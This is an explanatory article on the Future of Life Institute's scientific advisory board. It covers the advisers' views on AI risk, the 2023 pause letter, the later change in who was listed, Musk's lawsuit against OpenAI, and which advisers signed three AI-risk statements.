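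Rees saw AI as one of several dangers. Galef reported that Rees's Harvard talk in November 2014 was about existential risk in general, and he often put biotechnology first in his own writing. In 2002 he bet that bioterror or a laboratory error would cause a million casualties in a single event by 2020. He based his reasoning on how many people could cause a disaster. Building a nuclear weapon takes large, conspicuous facilities, but a few people with ordinary laboratory equipment might be able to alter a virus. An advanced AI system in 2014 was more like a nuclear weapon in this respect, since few organisations could hope to build one.

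Rees's predictions about the distant future were as bold as anyone's on the board. In his 2015 essay, *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future*, he expected machines to eventually do almost all the thinking, because chemistry and metabolism limit what a brain can do. He noted that cautious people expected this to take centuries. Hawking had told the BBC much the same about humans being superseded, but as a warning, whereas Rees described it more as the next stage of evolution, with human thought as a brief forerunner. Rees later worried less about a takeover than about societies becoming dependent on networks that might break down.

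### Better brains

At the launch, Church questioned whether a superintelligence would have to be a computer. Watson, the IBM system that beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, ran on about 200,000 watts, 10,000 times the roughly 20 watts a human brain uses. Church concluded that silicon is not the only route to greater intelligence and that biology might offer another.

The comparison shows that brains are remarkably efficient, but efficiency does not limit intelligence when electricity is plentiful. A company can make a computer bigger by adding racks, while the size of a brain is limited by the skull. Developers have since built AI on silicon, using huge amounts of electricity. Church's point is still relevant to safety, though, because rules that cover only computers would not apply to an enhanced or partly biological mind.

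He went further in his essay for the Edge collection, suggesting that combining human brains with machines might be both more likely and safer than a leap to purely silicon minds. He considered staying as we are dangerous too, since people would keep their ancient biases. The hybrids would at least start from something evolution has tested, unlike a silicon mind. But evolution also produced war, and a person with greatly enhanced abilities could be dangerous in familiar ways. Church later discussed these fields on FLI's podcast, in the episode *On the Future of Computation, Synthetic Biology, and Life with George Church*, in about 2020.

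Koch reached a similar conclusion from neuroscience. He told the Templeton World Charity Foundation that he had trained in physics and spent 27 years at Caltech before joining the Allen Institute, a brain research centre in Seattle. In *When Computers Surpass Us* (2015), a response to *Superintelligence* for *Scientific American Mind*, he took Bostrom's warning seriously. He called for a science of intelligence, based on people and their brains as the only example available, to work out what a machine might be able to do and what goals it might have. This is a reasonable research programme, but if the orthogonality thesis is right, human brains are a poor guide to a machine's goals.

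Two years later, in *The Wall Street Journal*, Koch argued that people should enhance their brains to keep up with AI. He imagined an implant that would read a thought about the US Constitution from the visual cortex, look up the relevant page online and write the contents back into the brain. The difficulty is that surgeons would have to test each generation of implants on patients over years, while a company can train a new model in months. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom had judged such implants an unlikely route to superintelligence.

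Koch also holds that a digital computer would have practically no consciousness, however intelligent it became, because he thinks consciousness depends on a system's physical structure and not on the program it runs. If he is right, the future Rees described might contain a great deal of thinking but almost no consciousness.

### Jobs, and ethics inside a company

Brynjolfsson focused on the people who work alongside machines. He and McAfee published *The Second Machine Age* in January 2014, and McAfee presented its themes of abundance and inequality at FLI's launch. Brynjolfsson's 2015 open letter on the digital economy is his clearest public statement as an FLI adviser.

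In *The Turing Trap* (2022), Erik Brynjolfsson argued that if machines imitate workers closely enough to replace them, the workers lose their bargaining power, and wealth and political influence pass to whoever owns the machines. If machines instead help workers do things they could not do before, the workers remain necessary and can claim a share of the gains. He thought that companies, researchers and tax systems all favoured replacement too strongly. His argument does not depend on machines having dangerous goals. It is close to the 2014 newspaper article's claim that the short-term impact of AI depends on who controls it.

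He has found evidence of both effects in his own research. With Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, he followed more than 5,000 customer-support agents as they began using an AI assistant. The agents resolved about 14 percent more problems an hour on average, and the least experienced gained the most. But Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19 percent below that of their peers. The two results are compatible, because employers may hire fewer beginners when each one gets more done. The gap alone does not prove that AI caused it, and the title of the 2026 paper begins *No Widespread Displacement*. But the gap fits the concern he raised in 2015, at least for people starting their careers.

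Rossi joined IBM in 2015 and later became its global leader for AI ethics. Her FLI grant funded research on groups in which people and machines make decisions together, and on how to build safety constraints and moral principles into the machines.

In one method from her later work, for example, she and her colleagues write down a person's preferences and a set of ethical priorities in the same mathematical form, then calculate the distance between them. The machine does what the person prefers unless the distance exceeds a set limit, in which case it looks for a compromise closer to the ethical priorities. A navigation system might accept a driver's preference for fast roads but refuse a short cut past a school at closing time.

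Russell wanted machines to learn what people want, and Rossi's method adds a separate check on whether people should have it. Someone still has to write the priorities and choose the limit, and in industry that person works for a company with products to sell. But Rossi could influence systems that customers used, which the academics on the board mostly could not.

She has been more reserved about superintelligence. As president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, she began a large study of the field's future, which the association published in March 2025. In its survey, 76 percent of respondents thought scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AI with general human-level abilities. They answered before the rapid advances of 2026, so the figure is better evidence of what researchers believed then than of what is likely now.

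### The actors and the astronomers

Alda contributed to FLI by helping other people explain themselves. Besides presenting science on television, he helped found a centre for communicating science at Stony Brook University and started a competition in which scientists explain difficult ideas to 11-year-olds, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Alan Alda*. That experience suited him to moderating FLI's launch, but the questions he asked there are poor evidence of his own opinion. In 2023, as an experiment with what AI could do, he had ChatGPT write a new scene for *M\*A\*S\*H*, the comedy that made him famous, and performed it with his former co-star Mike Farrell. He did not present it as a warning.

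Freeman's best-known remarks on AI are about his voice. In 2024 he thanked fans who had alerted him to unauthorised AI imitations of his voice, and in a *Guardian* interview in November 2025 he compared using it without him to robbery. He spoke as an actor protecting his work, not for FLI. He does not seem to have made any substantial public statement about AI as a threat to humanity.

Guth, Perlmutter and Faber seem to have said nothing in public about catastrophic risk from AI. Their presence on the board suggests they sympathized with FLI's aims, but those aims also covered biotechnology and nuclear weapons, so it is impossible to tell what they thought about AI.

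## How the list changed after 2018 and where Musk and Russell went

Hawking's death in March 2018 left FLI with thirteen of its original fourteen advisers. By March 2022 it probably had fourteen again, with Faber as the new member. FLI later stopped listing its advisers on its website, and no explanation from FLI is known. Musk and Russell both continued to warn about AI. Musk also founded a company to build it, and Russell campaigned for limits on what AI companies may do.

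### The board in 2022

The best evidence for the later membership is a March 2022 copy of Wikipedia's article on FLI, which describes a scientific advisory board of 14 people. It names nine living members: Alda, Church, Faber, Freeman, Musk, Perlmutter, Rossi, Russell and Wilczek. Adding the five original advisers it doesn't name (Bostrom, Brynjolfsson, Guth, Koch and Rees) brings the total to 14. So it's likely that only Hawking had left and that Faber had replaced him.

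This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the article also gave a figure of 14 for 2017, and its editors may have changed the names without updating the number. Their source was FLI's "Who we are" page, which one of them had last checked on 13 April 2020. Faber may have been on that page by then, or an editor may have added her to the article later. Rossi was the only woman on the board in 2017, so Faber joined between the 2017 count and March 2022.

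Sandra Faber is an astronomer at the University of California, Santa Cruz, where Aguirre also works, and she once wrote a paper on dark matter with Rees. Her Future of Life Institute profile, *Sandra Faber*, mentions that she has recently turned to the long-term future of humanity. It gives no joining date and doesn't call her an adviser, though it calls Rees an "FLI Advisory Board Member". The profile was still online in October 2025, but FLI could have written it years earlier. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Baron Martin Rees* also lists Rees as a board member, again without a date.

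### How the names disappeared

Two versions of the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) "About us" page survive. The older version describes the institute as consisting of "a Core Team, a Board, and a Scientific Advisory Board". Its timeline ends with a $25 million grant programme, which FLI announced in July 2021, and omits the well-known open letter of March 2023. FLI therefore probably wrote it between those two dates, although the surviving copy is from June 2026.

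The Future of Life Institute's *About us*, in the newer wording captured in September 2026, describes the institute as made up of its "Board, staff and external advisors". The wording appears to have changed in the summer of 2026, between the June and September copies, but it could have changed earlier if the June copy came from a page that FLI had already replaced.

By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's people page no longer named its advisers. It listed the five directors and the staff, and copies from September and November didn't list advisers either. FLI thanked its past volunteers on the page, but not its past advisers. The only person with "advisor" in his title was Mark Allworthy, the Middle East advisor, who was listed with the policy staff.

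FLI could therefore have removed the list at any time between March 2022 and July 2026. The advisers' individual profiles don't narrow this range. Alda's was still online in February 2026, but old pages often stay online after a website stops linking to them, and neither his profile nor FLI's *Morgan Freeman* describes its subject as an adviser.

It is also possible that FLI still has advisers but doesn't name them. The phrase "external advisors" is weak evidence of this, because FLI doesn't seem to update the page carefully. In September 2026 the "About us" page still gave a staff of "20+", while the people page listed about 40. Two guesses at why FLI dropped the list are that an institute with 40 employees needs famous names less than a group of volunteers does, and that Musk owns an AI company.

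### Who decides FLI's positions now

FLI gives its advisers no formal part in its decisions. According to FLI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, the policy team and the Board of Directors decide its policy positions, using academic research and "community input". FLI's *Finances* gives a similar account and lists conferences and consultations as the sources of outside opinion. Advisers could presumably contribute in these ways, as could anyone else. Among the directors, Aguirre is now president and chief executive, and Tegmark is chair.

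Donors have no role either, except for Tallinn, who is also a director. The largest donor by far is Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. His unconditional gift in 2021, worth about $665 million at the time, became FLI's endowment. In 2024 FLI spent about $17 million, roughly half of it on grants to other organisations, and raised only $85,000 from individual and new donors. The endowment covered the difference. That makes FLI's claim to independence fairly convincing, since no current donor could do it much harm by withdrawing.

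FLI also refuses money from big technology companies and from any company trying to build artificial general intelligence. The rule as stated covers companies, so it is unclear whether FLI would accept a personal gift from someone who owns one, as Musk does. The directors have adopted a conflict-of-interest policy.

### The pause letter

FLI's most famous campaign came after the last dated evidence of the full board. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not pause quickly. Other AI research could continue. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outsiders would audit. The rules were meant to ensure that any system following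 them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

Musk was among more than 1,100 signatories when Kahn (2023) reported on the letter on 29 March. The total later passed 31,000.

FLI said in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that its staff had written the letter in consultation with Russell, Bengio and the heads of several other organisations. The remaining signatories first heard of it when FLI asked them to sign. Russell was doing what one would expect of an adviser, but Bengio did the same without being on the board, so FLI may simply have wanted the opinion of two leading AI researchers. An early list of signatures, reposted in Career Settler's *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), gives FLI as the affiliation of four of the founders but gives only other jobs for Russell, Musk and Koch.

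One practical objection was that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. FLI answered that the amount of computation used in training was a good proxy, so a pause could apply above some threshold. Another objection was that other countries would catch up, but FLI replied that six months was too short for that. This is a reasonable answer, but six months is also very short for writing safety rules and having them audited, and FLI admitted that the wider reforms it wanted would take longer. It mainly hoped that the companies would use the time to coordinate. FLI believed that they might like to slow down but were afraid of losing ground to each other. If so, a pause that covered all of them could work where one company's restraint would not, but the labs did not pause.

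The letter angered some of the researchers it cited. The linguist Emily Bender called some of its claims "unhinged", according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist at the University of Connecticut, objected that AI could be dangerous without matching human intelligence, because its present uses could affect decisions about climate change and nuclear war. She did not dismiss the larger danger, and she later signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

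### The criticism of Musk's ties to FLI

Much of the press treated the letter as partly Musk's, as the headline's "Musk-backed" suggests. He had co-founded OpenAI and left before it took the lead, so critics suspected he was using FLI to slow down a rival. Tegmark told Reuters the suspicion was "quite hilarious". He said Musk had no role in drafting the letter and that it was not about one company.

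Tegmark's account of the drafting agrees with FLI's, though both come from the same organisation. It is less clear who FLI's main funder was. Critics cited reports that it was the Musk Foundation, whereas FLI now calls Buterin its largest donor by far. Both could be correct if the reports covered one year's donations and not the endowment. By 2023, FLI had enough of Buterin's money to do without Musk's.

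Critics had a stronger point about Musk's seat on the advisory board. Wikipedia still listed him as a member a year before the letter, but FLI's published answers about the letter don't mention him. Disclosing the connection would have done FLI little harm, since Russell's and Bengio's involvement is enough to explain what the letter asked for, without reference to Musk's business interests.

### Musk's AI company and his lawsuit

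In June 2023 Musk said he "didn't think anyone would actually agree" to the pause the letter called for (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*). That same year he founded xAI, which competes with OpenAI in building large AI models.

Each new company adds to what the signatories had called an "out-of-control race". A familiar defence of starting one is that, if nobody is going to stop, a person who worries about safety may do more good by running a leading company than by staying out, but every competitor can make the same argument.

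The contradiction came up in court in 2026, when Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. He accused Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and others of breaking their promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit for the benefit of humanity. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reported that he presented himself as a leading advocate of AI safety. OpenAI's lawyers countered that he had been happy with a for-profit company as long as he thought he could control it. During a discussion of humanity's future on 30 April, the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told Musk's lawyer that "despite these risks" Musk was creating a company "in the exact same space", according to Fortune (2026).

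Altman testified on 12 May. He denied that OpenAI and Microsoft had tried to "steal a charity" and argued that OpenAI had needed a for-profit structure to raise enough money. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), his testimony sharpened the question of whether either man would put safety ahead of money and control. Musk's stated view of the danger had changed very little since 2014. He still said that superhuman AI might kill everyone, but he was now among the people trying to build it.

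### Russell as campaigner and witness

Russell kept working with FLI's leaders on autonomous weapons. In June 2021 he and Aguirre published "Lethal Autonomous Weapons Exist; They Must Be Banned" in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. Russell had treated such weapons as a near prospect in *Slaughterbots*, but he and Aguirre now argued that they already existed.

After signing the pause letter, he spent some time explaining it. He complained in the World Economic Forum's *What The Letter Demanding To 'Pause AI Experiments' Is Really About* that there was "a lot of misunderstanding", including the idea that the letter would ban AI research.

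Stuart Russell testified for Musk in the OpenAI case on 4 May 2026 and was the only expert witness Musk's side called on AI technology, according to eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s ‘Tension’ Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026). His fee was $5,000 an hour. SecurityWeek reported his warning that the "winner take all" struggle over AI was itself a threat to humanity.

A fee of that size is a reason for some caution, but Russell had signed a letter against the AI race three years earlier, so he was not inventing an opinion for a client. His argument applied to xAI as much as to OpenAI, so it only partly helped Musk. It also did not resolve the main legal question, as eWeek pointed out, because a race can be dangerous whether or not OpenAI broke a promise to its founders.

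### Which advisers signed the three statements

Two shorter statements followed the pause letter. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, released in May 2023, said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It did not call for any particular action, so Altman was able to sign it, along with the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whose companies a pause would have stopped.

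FLI released the second, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, on 22 October 2025. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work can be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. More than 700 public figures had signed on the first day, according to RTHK's *Over 700 leaders urge caution in super AI race* (2025), and the total was close to 65,000 by the time of FLI's newsletter that month. FLI's press release for the October launch, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), is now dated March 2026.

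In that release, Russell denied that this was a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers think could cause human extinction. He was right that the prohibition is conditional, but he made it sound milder than it is. Lifting it would also require public support, which is not a safety measure, and a broad consensus among AI researchers, who disagree so much that reaching one could take decades, so a company could satisfy every technical test and still have to wait.

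The table covers the thirteen original advisers who outlived Hawking, and Faber.

| Adviser | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction-risk statement, May 2023 | Superintelligence statement, October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stuart Russell | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Elon Musk | Signed | Not found | Not found |
| Christof Koch | Signed | Not found | Not found |
| Erik Brynjolfsson | Not found | Signed | Not found |
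| Martin Rees | Not found | Signed | Not found |
| Frank Wilczek | Not found | Not found | Signed |
| Alda, Bostrom, Church, Faber, Freeman, Guth, Perlmutter, Rossi | Not found | Not found | Not found |

"Not found" means something different in each of the three columns. For the pause letter, the name is not among roughly the first 237 signatures. For the extinction-risk statement, it is missing from an incomplete list of several hundred prominent signatories. For the superintelligence statement, it is not among the names that FLI and the press chose to mention. Any of these people may still have signed, and those who did not may have disliked the wording or never seen the text.

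Koch's signature on the pause letter is slightly less certain than Russell's and Musk's, which other sources confirm. The only evidence for Koch's is the reposted list, and FLI acknowledged that pranksters had added false names to the letter before publication.

Brynjolfsson's signature is the most surprising, because almost all his public work on AI is about jobs and inequality. It shows that he also took the risk of extinction seriously. Wilczek, who had mostly written about armed machines, went further in 2025 by supporting a ban.

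Musk probably did not sign the superintelligence statement at its launch. FLI's press release named Prince Harry and the musician will.i.am but not Musk, and FLI would be very unlikely to have left out the world's richest man if he had signed. Signing would also have meant asking governments to prohibit something his own company, xAI, might build.
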